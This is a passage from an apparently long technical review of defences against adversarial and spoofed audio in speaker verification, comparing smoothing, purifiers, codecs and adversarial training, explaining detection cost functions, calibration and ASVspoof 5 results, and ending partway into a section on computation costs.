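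The attacker in the next table knew the whole system and altered each waveform in repeated small steps. The attack limit is the furthest that any sample could move, on a scale from −1 to 1. The figures are identification accuracy:

| Recogniser | σ | No attack | Attack limit 0.001 | Attack limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 100.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Original | 0.01 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
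| Original | 0.1 | 98.0% | 97.5% | 90.3% |
| Original | 0.2 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 82.2% |
| Retrained on noisy speech | 0 | 99.4% | 17.2% | 0.5% |
| Retrained on noisy speech | 0.2 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Retrained on noisy speech | 0.4 | 92.5% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

At σ = 0.01, smoothing causes no measurable loss of accuracy on genuine speech and stops nearly all the smaller attacks but none of the larger ones. Joshi and colleagues concluded that the noise level had to be about ten times the attack limit. Retraining the recogniser on noisy speech matters almost as much as the noise level, and recovers 10.7 of the 12.7 points lost at σ = 0.2.

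The effect of σ depends on how loud the speech is, so σ is hard to interpret alone. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) recommends reporting the noise relative to the signal, and where in the processing the system adds it. In 2026 Bai and colleagues added noise at σ = 0.01 to audiobook speech and measured the speech at about 15 decibels above the noise. Noise at σ = 0.2 is 26 decibels louder, so the speech would be about 11 decibels below the noise if both teams scaled their recordings alike. A recogniser still identifies 98% of the speakers at σ = 0.2, which suggests that the task is fairly easy.

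### A harder task exposes the damage

Joshi and colleagues compared smoothing with adversarial training and three purifiers that rebuild the speech. Defense-GAN looks for the closest spectrogram that a generative network can produce, a variational autoencoder compresses the spectrogram and reconstructs it, and a vocoder generates a new waveform from the spectrogram. With the settings they chose as best, identification accuracy was as follows:

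| Defence | No attack | Attack limit 0.001 | Attack limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, multi-step attacks | 75.5% | 72.7% | 39.4% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.2 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Defense-GAN | 96.3% | 23.6% | 2.8% |
| Variational autoencoder | 99.4% | 35.3% | 1.3% |
| Vocoder | 97.0% | 36.4% | 0.8% |
| Smoothing, then vocoder | 95.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% |

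(Small differences in the "no attack" column deserve little weight. Joshi and colleagues give the vocoder 97.0% in tests where the attacker can compute exactly how it responds, and 99.5% where the attacker has to approximate. With no attack, the attacker's knowledge can't matter.)

Of the defences compared here, adversarial training loses the most accuracy on genuine speech, and the loss grows quickly as the training attacks get stronger. Training against multi-step perturbations of up to 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 gave accuracies of 98.8%, 97.2% and 70.9% on genuine speech. One recogniser trained on strong one-step attacks overfitted to them, correctly identifying 96.1% of speakers under the same attack but only 46.4% on genuine speech.

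Joshi and colleagues described the purifiers' accuracy loss as very mild, at most 4.8 points. They then tested the vocoder on speaker verification, using about 37,000 trials and test recordings of at most five seconds. The EER on genuine speech rose from 2.20% to 3.08%. Adding smoothing at σ = 0.1 before the vocoder raised it to 21.29%, although speaker identification had tolerated twice as much noise.

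When identifying a speaker from a closed set of 40, the system only needs to score the right person above the other 39, so the noise can lower every score without changing the answer. A verifier applies one threshold to everybody, so lower scores can cause it to reject genuine speakers. The verification recordings were also shorter and came from YouTube rather than audiobooks, so the task was not the only difference between the tests. Still, a small loss in identification accuracy does not guarantee a small loss in verification accuracy.

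### Neural codecs and the mask diffusion detector

A neural codec compresses speech into codes from a learned codebook, then rebuilds the waveform from them. The compression also discards small perturbations. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested 15 versions in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*. The best detector, DAC, raised the EER on genuine speech from 2.88% to 3.32% when they used it as a purifier. They concluded that no codec removed the perturbations without also hurting genuine speech.

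Chen and colleagues also used the codecs in detectors, with alarm thresholds set on genuine speech. Against the subtlest attack they tried, the DAC detector caught 95.19% of adversarial recordings when it falsely flagged 5% of genuine ones, 90.97% at a false alarm rate of 1% and 83.29% at 0.1%. Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% therefore let through about 12 more attacks in every hundred.

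Two newer measurements of codecs as purifiers appear to contradict each other. For the mask diffusion detector of 2025, Bai and colleagues retrained three codecs under the same conditions as their own model, which learned from a modest collection of audiobooks. In 2026 Bai and colleagues used the same three codecs as their developers had released them:

| Purifier | Genuine EER, codec retrained (2025) | Genuine EER, codec as released (2026) | EER under a 50-step attack (2026) |
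|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| DAC | 33.0% | 1.70% | 18.85% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 40.6% | 2.50% | 9.85% |
| AcademiCodec | 51.4% | 5.35% | 8.65% |

The most likely explanation for the 2025 figures is the codec's training. A codec trained on too little speech can't reconstruct an unfamiliar voice, and an EER near 50% means that the output no longer identifies the speaker. The figures therefore show the risk of retraining a codec on a small dataset, and aren't a fair estimate of the accuracy lost with a well-trained one. In the 2026 results, the codec that loses the least accuracy on genuine speech also gives the weakest protection against the attack. The loss from DAC is small enough that it should be interpreted with care, since 1.25% and 1.70% of 2,000 target trials are 25 and 34 rejections.

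The mask diffusion detector has its own strength setting, the share of the spectrogram that it hides before rebuilding it. Bai and colleagues trained a separate model for each value:

| Share hidden | Genuine EER | EER under attack | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 19.2% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 18.0% | 96.9% |
| 25% | 6.2% | 17.6% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 27.6% | 76.3% |
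| 75% | 40.6% | 43.4% | 57.3% |
| 100% | 49.4% | 50.0% | 47.6% |

Beyond 25%, hiding more of the speech worsens both protection and accuracy on genuine speech, presumably because the model has to generate the missing parts of the voice. Even with nothing hidden, the EER on genuine speech is more than four times the undefended 1.4%, so much of the accuracy loss comes from the added noise and the reconstruction itself.

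Plain added noise shows a milder version of the same pattern. Bai and colleagues (2026) found genuine EERs of 2.20%, 2.95% and 4.35% at noise levels of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. Under the 50-step attack, the EER fell from 4.75% to 3.80% and then rose to 5.30%, so the strongest noise gave the highest EER on both genuine and attacked speech. Against the black-box attack, however, the strongest noise worked best of the three. The loss also varies with the recogniser. Bai and colleagues' learned noise purifier added 0.15 to 0.50 percentage points to the EERs of four verifiers.

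### Retraining a spoofing countermeasure

Countermeasures also lose accuracy when trained adversarially. Alavi (2026), in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, studied an attack that passes fake speech through one short filter, changing the balance of its frequencies so that the countermeasure classifies it as genuine. Alavi trained the countermeasure against eight such filters, which were updated throughout training to fool it. In a comparison fixed before the test, with five paired training runs, the EER under attack fell from 14.0% to 6.9%.

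Without the attack, the EER between genuine and fake speech rose in every run and on every test set:

| Test speech | Standard training | Training against filters |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Telephone and internet calls | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Unfamiliar codecs | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Recordings found online | 11.0% | 14.8% |

Which speech lost the most accuracy depends on how the loss is measured. The error rate grew fivefold on the familiar collection and by only a third on online recordings, but online recordings had the largest rise in percentage points. *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness* divides this rise by the difference between the original EER and 50%, the level of guessing. The loss on that scale is also largest for online recordings, at 9.7%, compared with 4.2% for the familiar collection.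 Publishing the EERs from before and after the defence is added lets readers calculate all three measures.

Some of this loss may have been avoidable. In a smaller follow-up, Alavi chose when to stop training by testing on fakes from systems absent from the training data. The standard countermeasure then had a lower EER than the one trained on filters, both under attack (18.3% against 19.5%) and on unfiltered speech (5.1% against 10.5%). A defence can seem to justify its accuracy loss simply because the undefended system was tuned less carefully.

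### Whose recordings suffer

None of these defence studies breaks down its accuracy loss on genuine speech by background noise, recording length, language or speaker group. The closest are Alavi's comparison of channels and Wang and colleagues' test of their detector, which raised false alarms far more often on noisy YouTube clips than on audiobooks. The omission matters because an average can hide a large loss in one group or recording condition. If a purifier raises the overall FRR by one point and all the extra rejections fall on a tenth of the customers, the FRR for those customers rises by ten points.

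Studies without a defence suggest where to look:

- **Compression.** Thakur, Yip and Chng (2025), in *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission*, found that three verifiers got steadily worse as codecs used fewer bits per second. They suspect that neural codecs preserve what sounds good to listeners at the expense of what identifies a speaker.
- **Language and accent.** Okocha and Grant (2026), in *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, ran seven codecs on three collections of African speech. The codecs differed in how well they preserved identity, and their ranking changed with the verifier. Automatic predictions of how good the speech sounds were a poor guide to the damage.
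- **Noise and echo.** In *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026), both substantially raised the EERs of several countermeasures that had led on clean recordings.
- **Manner of speaking.** *InterBias-SV* (2026) reports an average EER of 14.8% over 12 recognition models when both recordings are in a normal voice, and 20.9% when one of them is whispered.

A purifier could widen any of these gaps or leave them unchanged. To find out, the tester should run the paired test separately for each group, with the same threshold for all of them because the bank's system will have only one.

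## Combining the errors into one expected cost

A detection cost function combines the false acceptance and false rejection rates into one expected cost. It multiplies each rate by how often the trials it applies to occur and by the cost assigned to that error, then adds the results. The assigned costs make explicit how many rejected customers are considered as bad as one admitted thief, a judgement that the two error rates alone leave open.

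### Two checks that must both accept

Suppose the bank puts a countermeasure in front of its verifier and accepts a caller only if both accept. The countermeasure wrongly rejects 2% of customers and the verifier wrongly rejects 3%. If they make their mistakes independently, 98% of customers pass the countermeasure and 97% of those pass the verifier, so

combined FRR = 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.94%

Simply adding the two rates gives 5%, which counts twice the 0.06% of customers who would fail both checks.

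Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, worked out the combined error for each kind of trial in this way. The example column assumes that the verifier accepts 2% of ordinary impostors and 40% of spoofs, and that the countermeasure misses 10% of spoofs:

| Trial | What has to happen for an error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The countermeasure rejects, or it passes the recording and the verifier rejects | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.94% |
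| Ordinary impostor | The countermeasure passes the recording and the verifier accepts | 0.98 × 0.02 = 1.96% |
| Spoof | The countermeasure misses the spoof and the verifier accepts | 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% |

The bank could also run the verifier first, or both checks at once. The errors would be the same, but running one check first can reduce the computation needed for the other.

The two checks are often not independent. A bad phone line may lower both scores, so that the same customers fail both checks. Assuming independence causes little error for customers, because the combined FRR must lie between 3% and 5% whether or not the assumption holds.

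It matters much more for spoofs. In the example, the share of spoofs that get through could be anything from 0% to 10%. Kinnunen and colleagues describe a case at the low end, where a fake sounds very natural but barely resembles the victim. The countermeasure may well miss it, but the verifier will reject it. An attacker who tries many cloned voices against both systems and keeps the ones that pass raises the rate towards 10%. As with adversarial audio, the tester has to run both checks on the same recordings to find the true rate.

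### Three cost functions

The detection cost function (DCF) that NIST uses in its evaluations covers target trials and ordinary impostors:

DCF = C_miss × π_tar × P_miss + C_fa × π_non × P_fa

P_miss is the false rejection rate for target trials, and P_fa is the false acceptance rate for non-target trials. C_miss and C_fa are the costs of one error of each kind. π_tar and π_non are the shares of target and non-target trials that the tester expects in use. They add up to 1 and need not match the proportions in the test set.

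The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) adds spoofs. The 2018 version had four costs, but later papers use this simpler form:

t-DCF = C_miss × π_tar × P_miss + C_fa,non × π_non × P_fa,non + C_fa,spf × π_spf × P_fa,spf

The three error rates are the combined rates from the table above, which assume that the verifier's and countermeasure's decisions are independent. The expected cost is meant to judge a countermeasure by its effect on the whole system. Competition organisers can fix the verifier and its threshold so that entrants work only on the countermeasure.

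Kinnunen and colleagues recomputed the results of the ten best entries in each of two earlier competitions, and some rankings changed. Their figures for the 2015 competition also show how little a countermeasure can contribute when attacks are rare. With a spoof share of 0.1%, the cost was 0.1709 with no countermeasure, 0.1661 with the best one and 0.1660 with a perfect one. Even perfection would have cut the cost by less than 3%, because nearly all of it came from the verifier's mistakes on genuine speech. (The verifier was of an old type, and a modern one would leave the countermeasure a larger part to play.)

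The t-DCF needs separate scores from a countermeasure and a verifier, joined by the rule that both must accept. Many newer systems merge the two and produce a single score. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, therefore proposed an architecture-agnostic detection cost function:

a-DCF(t) = C_miss × π_tar × P_miss(t) + C_fa,non × π_non × P_fa,non(t) + C_fa,spf × π_spf × P_fa,spf(t)

It has the same three terms, but the tester measures each error rate directly from the system's final decisions at a threshold t. This requires no assumption of independence and works for any internal design.

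The a-DCF is also useful for purifiers and adversarially trained verifiers. The general form that Shim and colleagues give allows any number of trial types, so a tester can add a term for adversarial non-target trials with its own share and cost.

### How the attack share can reverse a ranking

Suppose the bank adds a countermeasure and also tightens its verifier's threshold slightly. These error rates are invented:

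| | Customers rejected | Ordinary impostors accepted | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| Defended | 5% | 1.5% | 5% |

A false rejection costs 1 and a false acceptance of either kind costs 10. If 90% of attempts come from customers, 5% from ordinary impostors and 5% from spoofers, the expected cost per attempt is:

- undefended: (1 × 0.90 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.05 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.05 × 0.40) = 0.228
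- defended: (1 × 0.90 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.05 × 0.015) + (10 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 0.0775

The defence cuts the cost by two thirds. Now suppose that only 0.1% of attempts are spoofs and 94.9% come from customers:

- undefended: (1 × 0.949 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.05 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.001 × 0.40) ≈ 0.033
- defended: (1 × 0.949 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.05 × 0.015) + (10 × 0.001 × 0.05) ≈ 0.055

The undefended system is now better. The two break even at a spoof share of about 0.74%, or one attempt in 136.

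The cost ratio matters as much as the attack share. Out of 100,000 attempts at the lower share, the defended system rejects 2,847 more customers and stops 25 more impostors and 35 more spoofs. That is about 47 extra rejections for each intruder stopped, which is too many if a false acceptance costs ten times as much as a rejection. The defence becomes worthwhile if a false acceptance costs 50 times as much, a plausible ratio for a bank.

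Real systems change places too. Shim and colleagues compared two single-model systems, S1 and S2, using the same costs of 1 and 10 and an impostor share of 1%:

| | EER against impostors | EER against spoofs | Cost at 5% spoofs | Cost at 1% spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.82% | 0.58% | 0.0222 | 0.0578 |
| S2 | 1.27% | 1.23% | 0.0268 | 0.0417 |

S1 has the lower expected cost when spoofs are common because it is better at stopping them, but S2 has the lower cost when spoofs are rare because it is better at telling people apart. The tester chose the best threshold for each system at each spoof share, so fixed thresholds don't explain the reversal.

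Shim and colleagues normalise these costs by dividing the raw cost by that of the lower-cost of two trivial systems, one that accepts everybody and one that rejects everybody. In the invented example with 5% spoofs, rejecting everybody would have a cost of 0.90 and accepting everybody 1.00, so the undefended system's 0.228 becomes 0.25. A normalised cost of 1 means that the system does no better than the lower-cost trivial system. All the published costs below are normalised.

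Nobody knows the right shares. Kinnunen and colleagues point out that a bank able to count its spoofs would have little need for research on detecting them. It is therefore sensible to compute the expected cost for several plausible shares and cost ratios and check whether the choice of defence changes.

### Equal error rates with three kinds of trial

Many researchers prefer an EER because it needs no costs or shares. Once spoofs are involved, there are several to choose from:

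| Measure | Target trials compared with |
|---|---|
| SV-EER (speaker verification) | Ordinary impostors |
| SPF-EER (spoofing) | Spoofs |
| SASV-EER (spoofing-aware speaker verification) | Impostors and spoofs pooled together |
| t-EER (tandem) | Impostors and spoofs, with a separate rate for each |

*t-EER* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces the t-EER for a countermeasure and verifier with separate thresholds. Many pairs of thresholds make the combined false rejection and false acceptance rates equal. The "concurrent" t-EER is the error rate at the one pair where the system rejects customers, accepts impostors and accepts spoofs at the same rate.

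The SASV-EER is the most popular of the four for a complete system, but Shim and colleagues "strongly discourage any further use" of it. It pools impostors and spoofs into one false acceptance rate, weighted by the number of trials of each kind, so the same system can get a different SASV-EER when the proportion of spoofs changes. An ordinary EER doesn't depend on how many target and impostor trials the test has, because the tester computes the error rate separately for each group.

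One of their own results shows how much the SASV-EER can depend on the shares of impostors and spoofs in the test. They set the verifier's threshold so low that it stopped few impostors, and used the countermeasure's score for the final decision. The SV-EER was 44.45%, close to guessing, and the SPF-EER was 0.65%. The SASV-EER was 21.51%, but it would approach 0.65% if almost all the attacks were spoofs and 44.45% if almost all were impostors. The a-DCF also depends on shares, but the tester has to choose and state them.

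They also object that nobody can adjust any kind of EER to suit a particular use. They advise anyone who must report EERs to give the SV-EER and SPF-EER separately. The t-EER avoids the problem of the mix but requires two separate scores.

Recent papers still report the SASV-EER. In *ELEAT-SAGA*, Asali, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2026) give it alongside the a-DCF, although Lapidot also co-wrote the paper that advises against the SASV-EER. They say they are following earlier work and that the two measures offer complementary views. Another major reason is probably comparison with earlier systems, because their table of those systems lists only SASV-EERs.

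They also call the a-DCF the more reliable of the two, and the choice affects their conclusions. Here are three versions of their system, all with the same speaker network, on a collection of found recordings called SpoofCeleb:

| Version | SASV-EER | Minimum a-DCF |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both tasks together | 7.77% | 0.1157 |
| Alternating between the two tasks | 8.22% | 0.1082 |
| Alternating, with further changes | 7.90% | 0.1151 |

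The version with the best SASV-EER has the worst cost, and the version with the worst SASV-EER has the best cost.

### Minimum cost, actual cost and calibration

The expected cost depends on the decision threshold, which can be chosen in two ways. For the minimum cost, the tester tries every threshold on the test set, scores each against the true answers, and reports the lowest result. For the actual cost, the tester fixes the threshold before the test. A bank using the system would incur the actual cost, because it also has to set the threshold in advance. The minimum cost is only what the system could achieve with an ideal threshold, and the difference between the two is how much a poorly set threshold adds.

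If the scores are log-likelihood ratios (LLRs), the right threshold follows from the costs and shares alone. For a countermeasure, the LLR is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if it's genuine than if it's spoofed. A score of 0 means that the evidence is evenly balanced, and 2.3 means that it favours genuine speech by ten to one. The operator should accept a recording if

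LLR > −log β, where β = (C_miss ÷ C_fa) × (share of genuine speech ÷ share of spoofs)

With costs of 1 and 10 and a spoof share of 5%, β is 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 and the threshold is −0.64. The countermeasure should accept a recording even if the evidence points slightly towards spoofing, because spoofs are rare. If the bank later expects more attacks, it can recalculate the threshold without running another test.

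Few neural networks produce true LLRs. Calibration converts their raw scores into LLRs, usually by multiplying each score by one constant and adding another. Engineers find the two constants by logistic regression on labelled recordings. If the multiplier is positive, the scores stay in the same order, so calibration changes the actual cost but not the EER or the minimum cost.

The cost of log-likelihood ratios, Cllr, measures the quality of the scores without fixing a threshold. If s is the score, each genuine recording incurs a penalty of log₂(1 + e^−s) and each spoofed one a penalty of log₂(1 + e^s). Cllr is the average of the mean penalty for genuine speech and the mean penalty for spoofs. A genuine recording with a score of 3 adds a penalty of 0.07, while one with a score of −3 adds 4.4, so Cllr penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that scored every recording 0 would have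 a Cllr of 1. With a Cllr above 1, a user who treated the scores as log-likelihood ratios would do worse than with no scores.

(Calibrating a countermeasure takes examples of spoofs, so the operator again has to guess what the attacks will look like.)

### ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in spoofing detection that began in 2015. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth competition, which provides the clearest example of systems with a low minimum cost but a very high actual cost.

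Earlier editions of ASVspoof drew on about 100 speakers recorded in an echo-free room. ASVspoof 5 used a collection of audiobook recordings that more than 4,000 volunteers had made on varied equipment. To create the attacks, one group of contributors built speech synthesisers, and the organisers trained stand-in verifiers and countermeasures, using the synthesisers' output as examples of spoofing. A second group then cloned voices and tuned the results against the stand-ins. There were 32 attacks: eight for training, eight for development and 16 for the final evaluation. Seven of the final 16 also used adversarial filters, and many recordings went through audio codecs.

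Track 1 tested countermeasures alone and Track 2 tested complete spoofing-robust verification. In the closed condition, the 54 participating teams could train only on data that the rules specified, and in the open condition they could add other data and large pretrained speech models. The organisers replaced the EER with minimum cost as the main measure for Track 1, with costs of 1 and 10 and a spoof share of 5%. (About 80% of the evaluation recordings were spoofed, a good illustration of why assumed shares and test-set proportions have to be kept apart.)

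Some of the leading Track 1 results were:

| Team | Condition | Minimum cost | Actual cost | Cllr | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T32 | Closed | 0.244 | 0.996 | 0.946 | 8.6% |
| T24 | Closed | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.418 | 10.4% |
| T45 | Open | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.792 | 2.6% |
| T36 | Open | 0.094 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 3.4% |
| T27 | Open | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.193 | 3.4% |

The organisers' two baseline countermeasures had minimum costs above 0.7, so the entrants had made progress at telling genuine speech from fake. But T45, which won the open condition, had an actual cost of 1.000, and so did 13 of the other 33 entries. A cost of 1.000 is the same as accepting every recording, as a bank with no countermeasure would.

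This happened because these teams had scaled their scores to lie between 0 and 1, while the threshold was −0.64. Every score was above the threshold, so their countermeasures accepted every spoof. T36 and T27 separate genuine speech from spoofs about equally well, but only T27's scores were close to being log-likelihood ratios.

The winning systems may still work, since a simple calibration could probably have removed much of the gap. The rules encouraged teams to submit LLRs but didn't require them, and the main measure didn't reward them. But a buyer can't tell from a ranking by minimum cost which system is ready to use. By actual cost, T27 would have won the open condition and T24 the closed one.

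In Track 2 the organisers used the a-DCF, assuming that attempts were 94.05% customers, 0.95% impostors and 5% spoofs. The best open system, again from T45, had a minimum cost of 0.076, compared with 0.687 for the organisers' verifier without a countermeasure. T45 submitted only a single combined score, so the organisers could compare it with the other systems using the a-DCF but not the t-DCF or t-EER. Adding a countermeasure doesn't always help much. One baseline combined the same verifier with AASIST, a detector that had done well on earlier ASVspoof data, and its minimum cost was 0.681. The published Track 2 results include only minimum costs, so they don't show how well any of these systems would perform at a threshold fixed in advance.

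### How well calibration repairs the scores

*BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how one team arrived at an actual cost of 1. The team's best single countermeasure had a minimum cost of 0.085 and an actual cost of 0.110 on the development data. When they rescaled the scores of three countermeasures to a common range and averaged them, the minimum cost fell to 0.069 but the actual cost rose to 1.000. They submitted this combination, which was an improvement by the competition's main measure, the minimum cost.

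Calibration also matters when a system combines two scores. Under certain assumptions, the best combined score is

L = −log(p_non × e^−L_asv + p_spf × e^−L_cm)

where L_asv and L_cm are the LLRs of the verifier and the countermeasure, and p_non and p_spf are the shares of impostors and spoofs among the trials that the system should reject. (This holds when both kinds of false acceptance cost the same.) Suppose a voice matches strongly, with L_asv = 4, but the countermeasure leans towards a spoof, with L_cm = −1. With the Track 2 shares, L is about −0.8. Simply adding the two scores would give +3, and a good voice clone would get in on the strength of its resemblance.

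The formula works only if both inputs are on the right scale. When Rohdin and colleagues calibrated the two inputs together, the minimum a-DCF of one system fell from 0.179 to 0.169 on the development data. Calibration can therefore lower the minimum cost of a combined system, although it can't lower that of a single detector.

*WeDefense*, a toolkit for detecting fake audio, provides a direct test of how much calibration helps. *WeDefense* (2026) reports actual costs on ASVspoof 5 before and after a calibration learned from the development data:

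| Countermeasure | Data | Actual cost before | Actual cost after | Cllr after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Development | 0.741 | 0.283 | 0.538 |
| ResNet18 | Evaluation | 0.887 | 0.723 | 0.914 |
| Pretrained speech model | Development | 0.121 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Pretrained speech model | Evaluation | 0.417 | 0.224 | 0.564 |

Calibration nearly halved the better system's cost on the evaluation data, but that cost was still almost five times as high as on the development data, where the calibration had been learned. Part of the gap arose because the new attacks were harder to detect, which calibration cannot fix. The rest arose because constants that suit one set of recordings may not suit another. According to the paper, such a mismatch often ruins calibration in practice.

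Much of the later work on ASVspoof 5 still focuses on measures that calibration doesn't affect. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) uses minimum cost and EER as its main measures. *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) trains its countermeasure to rank recordings correctly in order to improve those two measures.

The distinction also causes confusion. In *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025), the countermeasure with the lowest minimum cost, 0.117, has an EER of 5.44%, which is not among the ten lowest. The paper suggests that minimum cost can favour better-calibrated systems, but calibration doesn't change the minimum cost, so it can't be the reason. A more likely explanation is that the competition's cost function counts a percentage point of false rejections nearly twice as heavily as a point of false acceptances,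 so a system can have a low minimum cost without having a low EER.

### Spoofing-robust verification since ASVspoof 5

*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) reports a minimum a-DCF of 0.196 on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data, using one verifier and one countermeasure. T45's winning score was less than half that, at 0.076, but it came from an ensemble of 12 systems.

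ELEAT-SAGA, the 2026 system from Asali and colleagues, joins the two tasks more closely. It multiplies the numbers that represent the speaker by the countermeasure's score, which is between 0 and 1, so a recording that looks spoofed loses most of its speaker information and a genuine one keeps nearly all of it. Training alternates between the two tasks. When the system trains on ordinary speaker recordings, which are all genuine, the researchers fix the score at 1 so that an unreliable score can't distort what the system learns about voices.

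ELEAT-SAGA reached a SASV-EER of 1.22% and a minimum a-DCF of about 0.030 on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set. Its speaker network and countermeasure had SASV-EERs of 23.84% and 24.38% on their own. But an earlier baseline that simply added a verifier's and a countermeasure's scores reached 1.71%, and one previous system with the same two components reached 0.84%.

The benchmark is also easy by current standards. Its genuine speech comes from the echo-free recordings that ASVspoof 5 abandoned, and AASIST, the countermeasure inside ELEAT-SAGA, had an EER of 29% on ASVspoof 5 when the organisers used it as a baseline. On SpoofCeleb, the best version of ELEAT-SAGA had a SASV-EER of 5.02% and a minimum a-DCF of 0.0775. That a-DCF is far better than the official baseline's 0.290, but more than twice ELEAT-SAGA's own on ASVspoof 2019. Most of the difficulty on SpoofCeleb seems to be in telling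 speakers apart. The countermeasure alone had an EER of 0.26% against SpoofCeleb's spoofs, while the speaker network in the best version had 4.14% against ordinary impostors.

Another 2026 result shows a steeper decline. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) specifies the a-DCF with the same shares as ASVspoof 5. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026) describes one team's entry, which combined a pretrained speaker network with a countermeasure tuned for the task. Its a-DCF was 0.047 on the development set and 0.052 on the evaluation set, but 0.216 on the final evaluation set. A bank that had budgeted from the first two figures would have underestimated its expected cost by a factor of about four.

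## Measuring computation, memory and delay

A detection cost function counts only errors. A defence also uses processor time and memory on every call, whether or not anyone is attacking, and it keeps customers waiting. Eight measures describe these costs:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | The number of learned values in the model |
| Stored size | The space the model takes up on disk |
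| Peak memory | The most working memory the program occupies at any moment while processing a recording |
| Multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) | How many times the model multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, for one input |
| Delay | The time from the end of the speech to the decision |
| Real-time factor (RTF) | Processing time divided by the duration of the audio |
| Throughput | How many recordings, or hours of audio, a machine processes in a given time |
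| Energy | Average power multiplied by processing time, in joules |

A tester can calculate the parameter count and the MACs from the model's design, but has to measure delay, RTF, throughput, energy and peak memory because they also depend on the machine and the software. If a phone draws an extra 2 watts for half a second to check a voice, the check uses 1 joule.

Many papers count floating-point operations (FLOPs) instead of MACs. One MAC is a multiplication and an addition, so it normally equals two FLOPs, but some software labels MACs as FLOPs. Figures from two papers can therefore differ by a factor of two even when the amount of computation is the same.

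### From parameters to memory

Computers usually store each parameter as a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes. Many current countermeasures rely on a speech encoder with about 300 million parameters, which therefore needs

300,000,000 × 4 bytes = 1.2 GB

The parameters take 0.6 GB at two bytes each and 0.3 GB at one byte each. Rounding them to lower precision can change the scores, so the tester should measure the error rates again after the conversion.

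Peak memory is higher than the 1.2 GB taken up by the parameters, because the program also holds the audio, the software that runs the model, and the activations, which are the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. Activations grow with the length of the recordings and the number processed at once, while the parameters stay the same size. Some programs also briefly hold two copies of the parameters while loading them.

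In very small models, activations can take up far more memory than parameters. The detector in Shahriar (2026), *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning*, has 159,875 parameters, which take up 0.62 MB. Its activations peak at 42.07 MB, about 68 times as much. The 42.07 MB peak is for training, when the program keeps every intermediate result to correct the parameters. In use, the program can discard most of these results, so the peak should be lower.

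Stored size can mislead too, if the file contains only part of the system. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes a detector of telephone scams that adds 0.953 million trained parameters to an existing encoder with 94.372 million. The file with the trained part is 10.93 MiB, but the parameters of the complete system need 363.6 MiB. (The small file uses about 12 bytes per parameter instead of four, probably because it also contains data needed only to continue training.)

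### Few parameters, many operations

Researchers often call a model lightweight because it has few parameters, but such a model can still require a lot of arithmetic. *RawTFNet* (Xiao, Dang and Das, 2025) compared several countermeasures on the ASVspoof 2021 LA and DF test sets. LA contains synthetic and converted speech, and DF contains fakes that have also been through audio compression.

| Countermeasure | Parameters | MACs | EER on LA | EER on DF |
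|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 17.60 million | 0.8 billion | 9.50% | 22.38% |
| AASIST | 0.30 million | 8.9 billion | 10.51% | 21.07% |
| SE-Rawformer | 0.37 million | 6.1 billion | 4.98% | 20.26% |
| RawTFNet-32 | 0.17 million | 5.4 billion | 5.05% | 16.82% |
| RawTFNet-16 | 0.07 million | 2.9 billion | 4.50% | 18.53% |

RawNet2 has 59 times as many parameters as AASIST but needs only about an eleventh of the arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to RawNet2's large fully connected layers. A fully connected layer links every input to every output and uses each parameter once per pass. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the recording, so it reuses its few parameters many times. A filter with nine parameters, applied at 10,000 positions, takes 90,000 multiply-accumulate operations, as many as a fully connected layer with 90,000 parameters.

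The better choice therefore depends on which resource is scarce. AASIST needs 1.2 MB of storage and RawNet2 about 70 MB, which could rule RawNet2 out on a cheap door lock. RawNet2 might well be faster on a server with ample memory, but the comparison includes no measurements of delay or memory to confirm this. It also gives no audio length for the MAC counts, although the researchers trained their models on segments of about four seconds.

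### Fewer operations, no less time

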